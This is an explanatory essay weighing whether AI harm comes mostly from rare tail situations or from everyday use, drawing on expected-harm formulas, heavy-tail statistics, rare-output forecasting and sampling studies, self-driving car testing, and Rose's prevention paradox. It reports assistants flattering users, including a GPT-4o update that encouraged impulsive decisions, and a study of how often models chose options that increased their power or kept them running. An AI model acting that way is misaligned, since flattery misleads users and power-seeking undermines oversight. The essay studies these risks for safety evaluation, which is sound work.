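# Whether AI harms concentrate in rare situations or in common everyday use

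## What it means for harm to be concentrated

People who work on AI safety disagree about where most AI harm comes from. Some worry mainly about rare situations, such as an unusual request, an output that appears once in a million answers, or a single catastrophic failure. Others think most of it comes from ordinary use, through flattery, misplaced trust and errors in routine advice, repeated across hundreds of millions of people.

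The systems in question are mostly assistants built on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to write replies to whatever a user types. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two of the best-known examples. Their developers spend part of their effort on alignment, the work of getting a model to behave as its makers and users intend, and that effort is limited. Someone who thinks the danger lies in rare situations would spend it on strange and hostile requests, while someone who thinks it lies in everyday use would spend it on making routine answers more honest. (There is also a view in between, on which grave harm is rare but grows out of ordinary conversations.)

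Whether AI harms come from rare situations or common use is a different question from whether they have happened yet, though the two are easy to confuse. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing divide between people who prioritize AI's existential threats, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-run potential, and people who focus on risks that have already hurt somebody. Some harms that have already happened came from plainly atypical use, as in one incident in the paper where a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down. The gradual devaluing of human creative work, which the paper also mentions, would come from very common use and might take years to measure.

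### Head, tail and expected harm

If we sort the uses of an assistant by kind and count each kind, the head of the distribution is the common kinds of request and situation that make up most of the use, and the tail is the many kinds that each occur rarely. Anthropic publishes such counts in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Its sample of conversations from November 2025 contained over 3,000 distinct work tasks, and the ten most common accounted for 24% of the sample. By February 2026, the share of the top ten had fallen to 19% (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's June report (2026) instead sorted conversations by what they produced, most often explanations (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

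The most common tasks are mundane, and they make up a smaller share of use than one might guess. The top ten cover only a fifth to a quarter of use, and a majority would include many more tasks. Any single task in the tail is rare, but conversations about tail tasks are not. Which tasks count as rare also depends on how finely they are sorted. If "medical question" is divided into a hundred specific complaints, one common request becomes a hundred uncommon ones.

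How often a situation arises is only part of what matters. The failure rate is the probability that the model behaves badly in a given kind of situation, and it varies a good deal from one kind to the next. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes Anthropic's figures for sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests), which appeared in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance but in 38% of those about spirituality. Gaps in what a model has learned matter too. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, review how models lose or distort knowledge that appears infrequently in their training text, and they argue that existing evaluations obscure the problem. (A topic can be rare in that text and common among users, or the other way round.)

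Severity is how bad the result is when a failure does harm. Multiply the three quantities for each situation, add up the products, and the total is expected harm:

H = Σ n × p × s

Here n is the number of times a situation arises in some period, p is the failure rate in that situation, s is the severity, and the sum runs over all situations, including those whose harm has not happened yet. Harm is concentrated in a set of situations if they account for most of H.

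Li and colleagues, following the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, define risk as "the magnitude and likelihood of harm", a definition that applies to one hazard at a time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) leaves out magnitude and calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of queries (n) by the probability of failure on each (p). By that measure, two models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in expected failures once deployed. The ratio between models also depended on what counted as a failure, for example, on whether gibberish was included.

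The formula depends on a moral judgment, because the factor s puts lost afternoons and lost lives on one scale, and counting doesn't settle how many lost afternoons equal one lost life. *Claude's Constitution*, the document of principles that Anthropic uses in training, lists considerations that bear on how much weight a potential harm deserves, including its probability, its severity, whether it is reversible, how many people it reaches and how vulnerable they are. Someone who cares a great deal about irreversibility will assign an enormous s to human extinction. If severity is heavy-tailed, with its largest values so large that a few cases can make up much of the total, the choice of s for extinction can determine the whole sum.

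### Three meanings of "rare"

People on both sides of the dispute use the word "rare", often for different things.

A *rare request* is one that few users ever make, such as asking for the synthesis route of a nerve agent. Here n is tiny and s may be huge, and the natural remedy is to recognize the request and refuse it.

Another kind of rare case is a *rare bad output to a common request*. Suppose a million people ask how much of an ordinary painkiller an adult can take in a day, and the model answers correctly every time but one, when it gives ten times the safe dose. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study low probabilities of this kind in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that one sampled answer to it shows a given unwanted behavior, and they estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query. They found that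 many queries had a small but nonzero elicitation probability, including some that the model refused nearly every time.

A bad answer that is unlikely on any one query becomes likely over enough queries. If query i has probability pᵢ of eliciting a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer in k queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ). If every pᵢ is one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of producing a bad answer. If a million users each send one query, the chance that at least one of them gets a bad answer is about 63%.

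A *rare grave outcome of a common behavior* can follow from an ordinary request and an ordinary answer. Suppose a man complains about his family after an argument, and the assistant agrees that they have treated him badly. Nothing comes of that reply for nearly everyone who gets it, but if the user is sliding into a paranoid episode, it may help cut him off from the people who could have got him to a doctor. Only the person and the circumstances are rare, and OpenAI has noted that the signs can be hidden in otherwise ordinary conversations. A low rate can still mean many people. eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises* puts the 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent at about 1.2 million.

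Anthropic's principles include an exercise that fits this last kind of case. Claude should imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose its reply as a policy for all of them. It should answer a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, because most people who ask are curious or careful and the facts are easy to find. Other tasks might be so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could use them to cause harm.

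Much of the disagreement arises because people switch between these meanings. One person says the danger is in the tail, thinking of the nerve agent. Another says it is in everyday chat, thinking of the man with the family quarrel, though that harm is also a rare event. The painkiller error belongs to the head if cases are sorted by request and to the tail if they are sorted by output. The family quarrel also moves from head to tail if "complaint about relatives from a user near psychosis" gets its own entry in the sum. The total H is the same under all of these sortings, but the remedy changes. Refusing rare requests would not prevent the error on the painkiller question, and making a one-in-a-million slip rarer would not correct a habit of agreeing with people.

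### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day and causes three kinds of harm, all measured on the same severity scale.

| Kind of harm (invented) | How often | Units per case | Expected units per day | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 5% of conversations | 1 | 50,000 | 27.8% |
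| Serious harms | 1 in 10,000 conversations | 300 | 30,000 | 16.7% |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 10 billion conversations | 1 billion | 100,000 | 55.6% |

The "how often" column combines n and p. A figure of 5% could describe a model that errs on 5% of all requests, or one that errs on 10% of half the requests and never on the rest.

At a million conversations a day, the catastrophe happens about once in 27 years, so roughly 96 years out of 100 pass without it. In a year without the catastrophe, realized harm, meaning harm that has already occurred, totals 29.2 million units, with 62.5% from ordinary errors and the rest from serious harms. Expected harm also counts what might have happened, weighted by its probability, and the catastrophe accounts for about 56% of it. When it happens, the catastrophe causes as much harm in a day as everything else does in 34 years.

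Two people can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about where most harm lies. One may be counting realized harm, which in nearly every year comes mostly from everyday use, while the other is counting expected harm, which comes mostly from one rare failure.

In practice they would not agree on the figures, because the catastrophe row is the one nobody can measure. The catastrophe's share of expected harm would fall to 11% if it were ten times less likely and rise to 93% if it were ten times more likely. It would take a long time to learn from experience which rate is right. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 69% at the rate in the table and 96% at a tenth of that rate. A decade without one is likely at either rate, so it would be only weak evidence for the lower one.

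Realized harm is also hard to measure because people record only some of it. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) draws on the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses, but warns that it depends on journalism and so over-represents events that grab attention. Overreliance, which means trusting or depending on an AI system more than its reliability warrants, rarely takes the form of a single incident that anyone could report. Almost none of the 50,000 daily errors in the invented service would appear in such a collection, although they are the largest part of what actually happens.

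### What developers train and test on

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, which gives it knowledge and fluency. In post-training, it learns to behave as an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a post-training procedure in which the company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and the company adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's behavior. Some signals come from human ratings, such as ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Anthropic also uses written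 principles. During training, the model critiques and revises its own responses against these principles, so the company does not rely on human feedback alone (Fortune, 2026).

All of this happens on a finite set of prompts that somebody has to choose. Behavior on other prompts depends on transfer, the extent to which training on one kind of situation changes behavior in another. Anthropic prefers to cultivate judgment partly for this reason, arguing that rules often fail to anticipate every situation.

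Testers face the same choice more starkly, because they can run far fewer queries than users do. Jones and colleagues put a typical evaluation at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in deployment. Testers can use those few queries on hard cases. OpenAI does this for conversations about suicide and psychosis, picking examples that are likely to draw a bad response. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) cautions that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a test can reveal a grave failure but cannot show how often users will encounter it. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, add that the prompts can also be narrow, or recognizable to the model as tests.

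The alternative is to sample what people actually ask. OpenAI has tried this by having a new model, before its release, write new replies to about 1.3 million past conversations. Researchers then count how often each problem appears and later compare the count with real use, according to The Decoder. The method works well for common problems. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and actual rates across 60 pairs of misbehavior category and model release. The forecasts were more accurate than those from adversarially chosen prompts in all four comparisons where a category's rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only two of five where it changed less.

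Yet a sample of 1.3 million conversations from the invented service would contain some 65,000 ordinary errors and 130 serious harms, and would have about one chance in 7,700 of containing the catastrophe. Jones and colleagues try to overcome this limit by extrapolating from the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to the highest ones in a much larger deployment. When they forecast misuse risk at 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. This is a real improvement, but it assumes that the test queries resemble those in deployment, and the forecasts reached only 90,000 queries, far fewer than 10 billion.

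Developers can also miss common harms. When OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. Staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, but no launch test tracked it. The other evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI overrode a few expert testers who felt that something was slightly off. The released model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days, then started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

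## The case that the worst harm lies in rare situations

Common failures often get fixed quickly, because many people run into them and the developer has evidence and a reason to act. The flattery in OpenAI's update, for example, was too common to go unnoticed for long. The case for worrying most about rare situations starts with failures that nobody has run into yet. Some of these could do more damage in a day than flattery does in years, and nobody would report or start fixing them until after the damage.

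### Black swans and long tails

*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) extends the term "black swan" to harms from the widespread use of unsafe AI. Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, popularized the term in a study of financial crises. A black swan is an event that hardly anyone expects, that has extreme consequences, and that seems easy to explain afterward. Kolt, a legal scholar, counts the 2008 recession and the COVID-19 pandemic among his examples, though Taleb objects to including the pandemic. In the case of AI, software that optimizes farming might cause large-scale crop failures. A tool for discovering drugs can also design poisons. One group of researchers found that theirs generated the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons in less than six hours.

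Kolt argues that such risks get little attention partly because people, including lawmakers, tend to overlook improbable disasters. Conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks that seem unlikely or are hard to quantify. The companies that build AI also do not pay for harm that spreads thinly across society.

His category isn't limited to rare situations, though. It includes systems that talk with millions of people and subtly shift a society's values, which would result from everyday use. He calls a harm a black swan if it is large and hard to predict, and ordinary requests can lead to harms that are both.

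*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) makes this case with examples from automated trading and self-driving cars. In the 2010 Flash Crash, automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements and set off a feedback loop that wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. Even a stop sign can appear in many unusual ways. It may be tilted or half hidden, and a car should ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down or one on somebody's shirt.

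Even models trained on internet data and petabytes of driving data still failed in unusual road scenarios, and Hendrycks and colleagues expected worse in settings larger and more connected than a road. They also thought developers had reasons to make a system fairly robust but few to prepare it for events outside anyone's experience. They wanted AI to handle such events better than people do, because whole societies had responded so badly to the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. In the safety engineering chapter of his later textbook, Hendrycks still counts attention to improbable, high-impact events as part of any competent risk management.

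Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably see no grand prize, even though that is the outcome people care about most. Severe crashes are so rare per mile that they are just as easy to miss. Some dangerous situations happen to end without injury, but Koopman writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that "getting lucky doesn't scale."

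### How a few events can carry most of the harm

The lottery comparison depends on how much of the total sits in the largest outcomes. The standard way to calculate this for heavy-tailed quantities is the Pareto law, named after Vilfredo Pareto, who noticed that 20% of Italy's population owned 80% of its land. Applied to harm, the law gives the probability that an event is worse than some severity x as

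P(X > x) = (m / x)^α

where m is the smallest severity that counts as an event and α sets how fast the large events thin out. If α is 2, events beyond ten times a given severity are 100 times rarer than events beyond that severity. If α is 1.16, they are only about 14 times rarer.

To find how much of the total the worst events carry, let q be the fraction of events that we count as the worst. Setting the probability above equal to q gives the severity at which this group begins, h = m × q^(−1/α). The average severity of all events is αm/(α − 1), as long as α is greater than 1. A Pareto tail keeps the same shape wherever we cut it, so the average severity above the cutoff is αh/(α − 1), which is h/m times the overall average. The worst events make up a fraction q of the cases and are h/m times as bad as the average case, so their share of the total harm is

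q × h/m = q^(1 − 1/α)

| α | Share of the worst 20% of events | Share of the worst 1% | Share of the worst one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 4.6% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 45% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1.16 | 80% | 53% | 15% |
| 1.1 | 86% | 66% | 28% |

If harm follows a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.16, the worst 20% of events do 80% of the harm. The worst 1% do more harm than the other 99% combined, and the worst one in a million does about 15% of the total. With an α of 2, that one-in-a-million event does very little of the harm.

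When α is close to 1, the average of past harms is also an unreliable estimate of the true average. Suppose again that α = 1.16, and that someone has records of 1,000 events. The worst one in 10,000 events account for 28% of all harm, but about nine in ten such sets of records will contain none of them. In those sets, the average harm will be about 28% too low. In the remaining sets, which contain at least one such event, it will be about 3.7 times the true figure. The errors cancel out over many sets, but we have only one, and its average will probably be too low.

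Estimates of how concentrated harm is suffer from the same problem. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, calculated the top events' apparent share of the total in samples of different sizes, using α = 1.1, and found that samples understate the true share. The bias shrinks quickly as α moves away from 1 and is weak near 2. According to Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), the bias stays significant for very heavy tails even in very large samples. A harm record in which no single event dominates is therefore weak evidence that no event ever will.

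The calculation sorts events by how badly they turned out, which does not show whether the request behind the worst one was unusual. Even if a few events cause most of the harm, rare situations cause most of it only if the worst events come mainly from unusual situations. That seems plausible for nerve agents and much less so for a family quarrel.

### Rare failures at scale

Rare failures are hard to avoid when a system has many users. If one query in a million fails on average, a million queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one bad answer. The expected number is 1, because the 26% chance of two or more offsets the 37% chance of none.

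The chance of at least one harmful output is easy to confuse with the expected number of harmful outputs, which is the number of queries times the probability per query. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as roughly equal. This works when the expected number is small. If it is 0.01, the true chance is 0.995%, close to the approximation's 1%. If it is 1, the true chance is about 63% but the approximation gives 100%, and if it is 5, the approximation gives 500%, which is impossible for a probability.

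When each further error may hurt another person, as with wrong painkiller doses, the expected number of failures matters, but for a catastrophe that only has to happen once, we need the chance of at least one. If one query in a million failed, a service that handles a billion queries a day would produce about 1,000 failures daily, with practically no chance of a day without any. To keep the chance of even one failure in a billion queries below 1%, the failure rate would have to be under about one in 100 billion.

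Scale multiplies common failures as well as rare ones, so it doesn't by itself show that the worst harm lies in rare situations. A 5% error rate over a billion queries produces 50 million errors. But at large scale, a failure can't be dismissed because it is unlikely on any one occasion, so the comparison with everyday harm depends on severity.

A rare situation can also suddenly become common. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, a 2019 post on Koopman's safety blog, warns against treating failures across a fleet as independent, because every vehicle runs the same software with the same defects. During a blizzard, or on Halloween when pedestrians wear costumes, many cars can encounter the same unfamiliar conditions on the same day. Attackers can also exploit one weakness everywhere at once.

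A popular assistant is in a similar position, since all its users talk to a few models. Once somebody finds a request that makes one of these models fail, other people can copy it, and a rare request may become common within days. Hendrycks and colleagues add that malicious users have an incentive to look for new methods, because developers can block familiar ones more easily.

### Why testing leaves the rare cases behind

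Koopman's main argument concerns the problems that remain after developers have tested a system and fixed what they found. Brute-force testing is already expensive. In the slides for his talk *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he supposes that a car has one critical mishap every 100 million miles. Testers would need to drive 300 million to one billion miles to measure that rate, and a billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

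He then imagines testing two cars for a billion miles each. Both cars meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and they differ only in how many kinds of surprise they can meet.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between encounters with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles between surprises before testing | 1 million | 1 million |
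| What a billion test miles reveal | Every kind, about 10 times each | About 1% of the kinds |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |

The two cars look equally dangerous at the start. Testing nearly perfects one and barely improves the other, even though the engineers fix every problem they find in both. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), another of Koopman's posts, concludes that simply driving the car and fixing each failure may never make a car like the latter safe enough.

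Real systems fall somewhere between the two. Koopman's *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020) gives a rule of thumb that 90% of the problems a car runs into come from the most common 10% of edge cases, the situations its designers did not prepare for. The other 90% of edge cases cause only 10% of the problems, but hardly any turn up in testing. Early fixes therefore bring large gains, which shrink as testing continues. A long run without new surprises may mean only that finding more has become too expensive.

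Simulation helps only with situations that somebody has thought of. Koopman describes a test car that had trouble the first time it encountered kangaroos, because it estimated distance by assuming that an animal's feet are on the ground. A billion simulated miles without kangaroos would not have exposed the fault. Rerunning the same tests after each repair is similarly limited, because it shows only that the system is free of the bugs those tests can find. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, also points out that every software update and every change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience.

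*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) says the root cause of the safety problem is the rarity of dangerous events combined with the enormous variety of driving situations. *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective* (2025), a position paper, goes further and argues that catastrophic failures are inevitable in complex AI systems. It says a system chooses whatever works best in its own model of the world, and disaster occurs when that choice works far worse in the real world. Even if such failures are inevitable, it remains unclear how much of the total harm they would cause.

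Recent experience with robotaxis complicates the claim that developers fix common hazards and leave rare ones. Tech Brew (2026) reports that many robotaxi mishaps happen in situations too common to count as edge cases, such as the trouble Waymo's cars have had around school buses. Koopman mentions a school district that tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses, without success.

Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it may be on the street. He adds that if a car makes a mistake and no equipment is broken, it has by definition met an edge case. This rule is sensible for an engineer looking for what the training missed, but it makes the claim that failures come from edge cases true by definition. Meeting a school bus at eight in the morning is common, so if a car fails there because of a gap in its training, that failure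 counts toward the harm of everyday use.

The arithmetic with the two cars also assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. If learning about one odd stop sign helps a car with the next fifty, testing achieves far more than 1%, so the argument depends on how well training on familiar cases transfers to unfamiliar ones. Rare cases are also not always hard. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a system may handle a case correctly even if the case never came up in development. Similarly, a chatbot may give a harmless answer to a question about repairing a particular antique clock, even if it has never processed one like it.

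How much remaining risk people can accept depends on who is in control. Koopman notes that a system that rescues a human driver from nine mistakes in ten is a success, provided it does no harm the tenth time. A self-driving car has no human driver as a backup, so he says its reliability needs "lots of nines". Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels data about edge cases, told Tech Brew that traditional carmakers had hoped 99.9% would be enough but learned they needed closer to 99.997%. An assistant whose user checks its answers is more like the driver-assistance system, while an AI agent that acts without supervision is more like the self-driving car.

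### Estimating failures too rare to see

Researchers can try to estimate the likelihood of failures that are too rare to appear in a test. For language models, one method predicts how bad the worst of many untested queries will be, and another measures the small probability of failure on a single query.

Jones and colleagues developed the forecasting method. A test query usually gives a yes-or-no result, so a hundred safe answers reveal little about how close the model came to failing. Elicitation probabilities, which measure how likely each query is to get a bad answer, contain more information. If the worst query in a small test has a 0.1% chance of getting a bad answer and the next worst has 0.05%, the pattern among the highest probabilities gives some idea of how high they would go in a larger set.

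To use that pattern, they turn each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. For each of the ten highest scores in the test, they work out what fraction of the queries scored at least that high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, predicts that under fairly general conditions the logarithm of that fraction will fall roughly in a straight line as the score increases. They fit a line to the ten points and extend it to the score that only one query in 90,000 should exceed, and then they turn that score back into a probability.

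Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and that the score on the line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in queries. The forecast probability for the worst query would then be about 1.5% among 10,000 queries and about 8% among 100,000. A failure that looks negligible in the test would therefore happen regularly on at least one query in deployment.

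Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Across all the test and deployment sizes in their main experiment on the worst query, 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten, compared with the 86% mentioned earlier for one pair of sizes. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, roughly a factor of 50, so some misses were very large. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error because they reassure the developer. The method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

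The forecasts also worked in a setting without hostile users. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions like those businesses give an assistant, and asked how often each would lead the model to choose an option that increased its power or kept it running. Forecasts of the highest probability on a question were off by 0.05 on average. But the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may behave differently when it is free to act.

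Ten data points are few, and a different sample of test queries can move the line. The assumption that test queries resemble those in deployment is weakest for new uses and for attackers who adapt to the model. In Koopman's terms, the method can predict how often the car will fail on roads like the ones it was tested on, but it can't predict failures caused by something the tests didn't include, such as kangaroos.

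Angell and colleagues studied how to measure elicitation probabilities with fewer samples. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, 500 ordinary samples have a 95% chance of containing none. They use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful ones more often. To correct for the alteration, they weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

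In a simple example, the altered copy gives a harmful answer one time in ten, so about 50 of 500 samples are harmful. If each of these answers is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, each counts as a thousandth of a case, and the original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. In practice, this ratio varies from answer to answer, and the estimate becomes unreliable if the copy differs too much from the original. Angell and colleagues found that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling.

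They also show that testing a single answer per request can miss much of a model's harmful behavior. They gave five openly available models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the models. With randomness switched off and one answer per request, Olmo-3-7B responded harmfully to 0.3% of the requests and Llama-3.1-8B to 1.6%. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose to 17.9% for Olmo and 74.0% for Llama. Qwen2.5-7B matched Llama's 1.6% on the single-answer test but reached only 63.9% with 10,000 answers, so a test with one answer per request can also miss differences between models.

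The 74% is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000, not the share of answers that were harmful. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests. The judge flagged far fewer requests for Olmo, which suggests that false alarms do not explain most of Llama's figure, though the judge might make more mistakes on one model's style of answer than on another's.

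Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, none intended to get around the safeguards. In one case, the probability went from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A precise measurement of one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk when the next person asks the same thing differently. However, estimates from 30% of the paraphrased requests predicted the worst risks in the remaining 70% fairly well, so measuring many wordings does help.

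The method needs access to a model's internal workings, which outside testers of commercial systems usually lack. Angell and colleagues applied it only to single exchanges with relatively small models, not to long conversations or models that reason before they answer. More importantly for the dispute, both methods estimate probabilities but not how much harm a bad answer would do. A chemical recipe that the judge marks as harmful may be useless to the person who receives it. Calculating expected harm therefore also requires a separate estimate of severity.

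### If nobody knows how heavy the tail is

Nobody has a reliable value of α for AI harms, although incident records and expert surveys offer some clues. A critic can therefore reasonably object that the argument lets anyone imagine a disaster, assume a heavy enough tail, and rank it above every harm that researchers have measured. In the earlier worked example, the catastrophe's share of expected harm depended on a probability that a decade of experience could barely test. The Pareto law also overstates the share of harm from the most extreme events, because it has no upper limit on severity, while the number of people who could be harmed is finite.

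Taleb replies that uncertainty about α is itself a reason to take the tail seriously. In *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* (2012), he argues that samples tend to make tails look thinner than they are, and that someone unsure which of several exponents is right should reason from the lowest. Suppose I think there is a 90% chance that α is 2 and a 10% chance that it is 1.16. For events more than 100 times as severe as the minimum, the heavier tail still supplies 84% of the probability, so the 10% chance largely determines how often I should expect such events.

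This argument works against someone who wants to ignore the tail because its weight is unknown, but it is a poor answer to the complaint about arbitrary priorities. The same arithmetic applies to any harm whose worst case is uncertain, so an unknown α gives no reason to prioritize one imagined disaster over another. For example, a slow loss of trust in public institutions, caused by millions of ordinary conversations, could also have a heavy tail.

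Kolt's position is more moderate than his title suggests. He rejects the precautionary principle, which would put safety ahead of everything else, because restrictions can backfire and may delay technology that makes AI safer. He also considers maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar whose work Kolt draws on, thinks maximin is usually a bad guide to policy but useful when nobody can assign probabilities to the dangers. Kolt himself asks only that cost-benefit analysis give more weight to worst cases. He doesn't say how much more, which is largely what the dispute over priorities is about.

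Some precautions make sense whatever the value of α. Taleb recommends limiting how much one can lose, so that the probability of the loss matters less. For an AI agent, this could mean a cap on the money it can spend or the computer systems it can reach. Koopman describes a related approach in robotaxis, which call a remote human assistant when they are uncertain what to do. That works only if the car detects that it needs help, and machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for. A fixed cap works even if the system doesn't detect a problem. It also stops the agent from doing some useful work, but a developer can estimate how much from ordinary use, without knowing α.

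## The case that most harm comes from everyday use

The case for worrying most about everyday use is that hundreds of millions of people use AI assistants, so slightly bad advice can do a lot of harm in total even if each person loses little or runs only a small risk. Because so little is at stake for each person, nobody raises an alarm. A spending cap on an AI agent does nothing to prevent this kind of harm.

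### Many people at small risk

In *Strategy of prevention*, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1981) described the "prevention paradox", in which a measure that greatly benefits a whole population may offer very little to each person in it. One of his examples is seat belts, which save many lives even though most people who wear one would have got home safely without it.

In a later lecture, Rose illustrated the arithmetic with Down's syndrome. Mothers aged 40 to 44 had a risk of 13.1 per 1,000 births, while mothers under 30 had a risk of 0.7. But the younger mothers had 78% of the babies, and therefore 51% of the babies with Down's syndrome. Mothers of 40 and over had 1% of the babies and 13% of those with the condition. Screening only the mothers at highest risk would have missed most of the cases.

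Doctors tend to favor finding and treating the people in most danger, which Rose called the high-risk strategy. His alternative, the population strategy, lowers a small risk for everyone. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, Stephen John mentions minimum alcohol prices and routine prescription of cholesterol-lowering statins as controversial policies that people defend in this way.

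The same arithmetic applies to an AI assistant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 million users are seriously ill and often ask about their medication, and that 1 in 100 of them ends up in hospital each year because of a bad answer. Another 500 million users are mostly healthy, and their yearly risk is 1 in 10,000. That makes 10,000 hospital cases a year among the seriously ill and 50,000 among the mostly healthy, so even perfect protection for the seriously ill would leave five-sixths of the cases.

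The larger group has one-hundredth of the risk, so it produces more cases only if it has more than 100 times as many people. Here it has 500 times as many, so it produces five times as many cases. The seriously ill would still account for more of the harm if their cases were more than five times as bad on average.

The result also depends on the risk among healthy users, which is very hard to measure. If it were 1 in 100,000, they would have 5,000 cases, half as many as the seriously ill. A trial with 1,000 healthy participants would have a 90% chance of containing no cases if the risk were 1 in 10,000 and a 99% chance if it were 1 in 100,000, so it could hardly distinguish the two rates. Moreover, the assistant is responsible only for cases that would not have happened without it, and some of these users would otherwise have followed a bad website or ignored their symptoms.

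Rose also argued for looking at whole populations because comparisons between individuals can miss a cause they all share. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he said, studies comparing people with and without lung cancer would conclude that the disease was genetic, because only differences in susceptibility would show up. He found a real example in Scotland, where the water is soft everywhere and its softness has no visible relation to deaths from heart disease. Across Britain as a whole, where the water varies, towns with softer water had more of these deaths.

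AI assistants could produce the same blind spot. If nearly everyone uses one, and all assistants flatter their users to a similar degree, comparing users will mostly show who is easily flattered. To measure the flattery's effect, researchers would need people who use a different kind of assistant or none, or records from before assistants became common. A randomized trial can create such a comparison, but only while it lasts.

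Vulnerable people are also hard to identify in advance. In a British heart disease project that Rose cites, the 2% of men with both risk factors and early signs of disease had 12% of the heart attacks over five years. Most heart attacks happened to other men, and 78% of this highest-risk group did not have one. By contrast, Rose calculated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by a modest 10 mm Hg would prevent about 30% of the deaths due to high blood pressure.

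A developer can apply a population strategy more easily than a health ministry can, because it can change how a model answers everyone without persuading millions of people to change their habits. But a measure that offers each person a tiny benefit can easily do more harm than good. Rose gives the example of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug. In a large trial, it seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though its fatal complication rate was only about 1 in 1,000 per year. If an assistant became so cautious about medical questions that a few users in every thousand missed useful advice, that caution could likewise do more harm than it prevented.

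Rose also warned that people have little reason to support such measures. A healthy user of a slightly more honest assistant will probably never know what harm it prevented, and may miss the flattery. Rose still wanted doctors to treat high-risk patients. He thought the two strategies rarely competed, but that the first priority should be to address whatever makes a disease common.

### Harm that builds up

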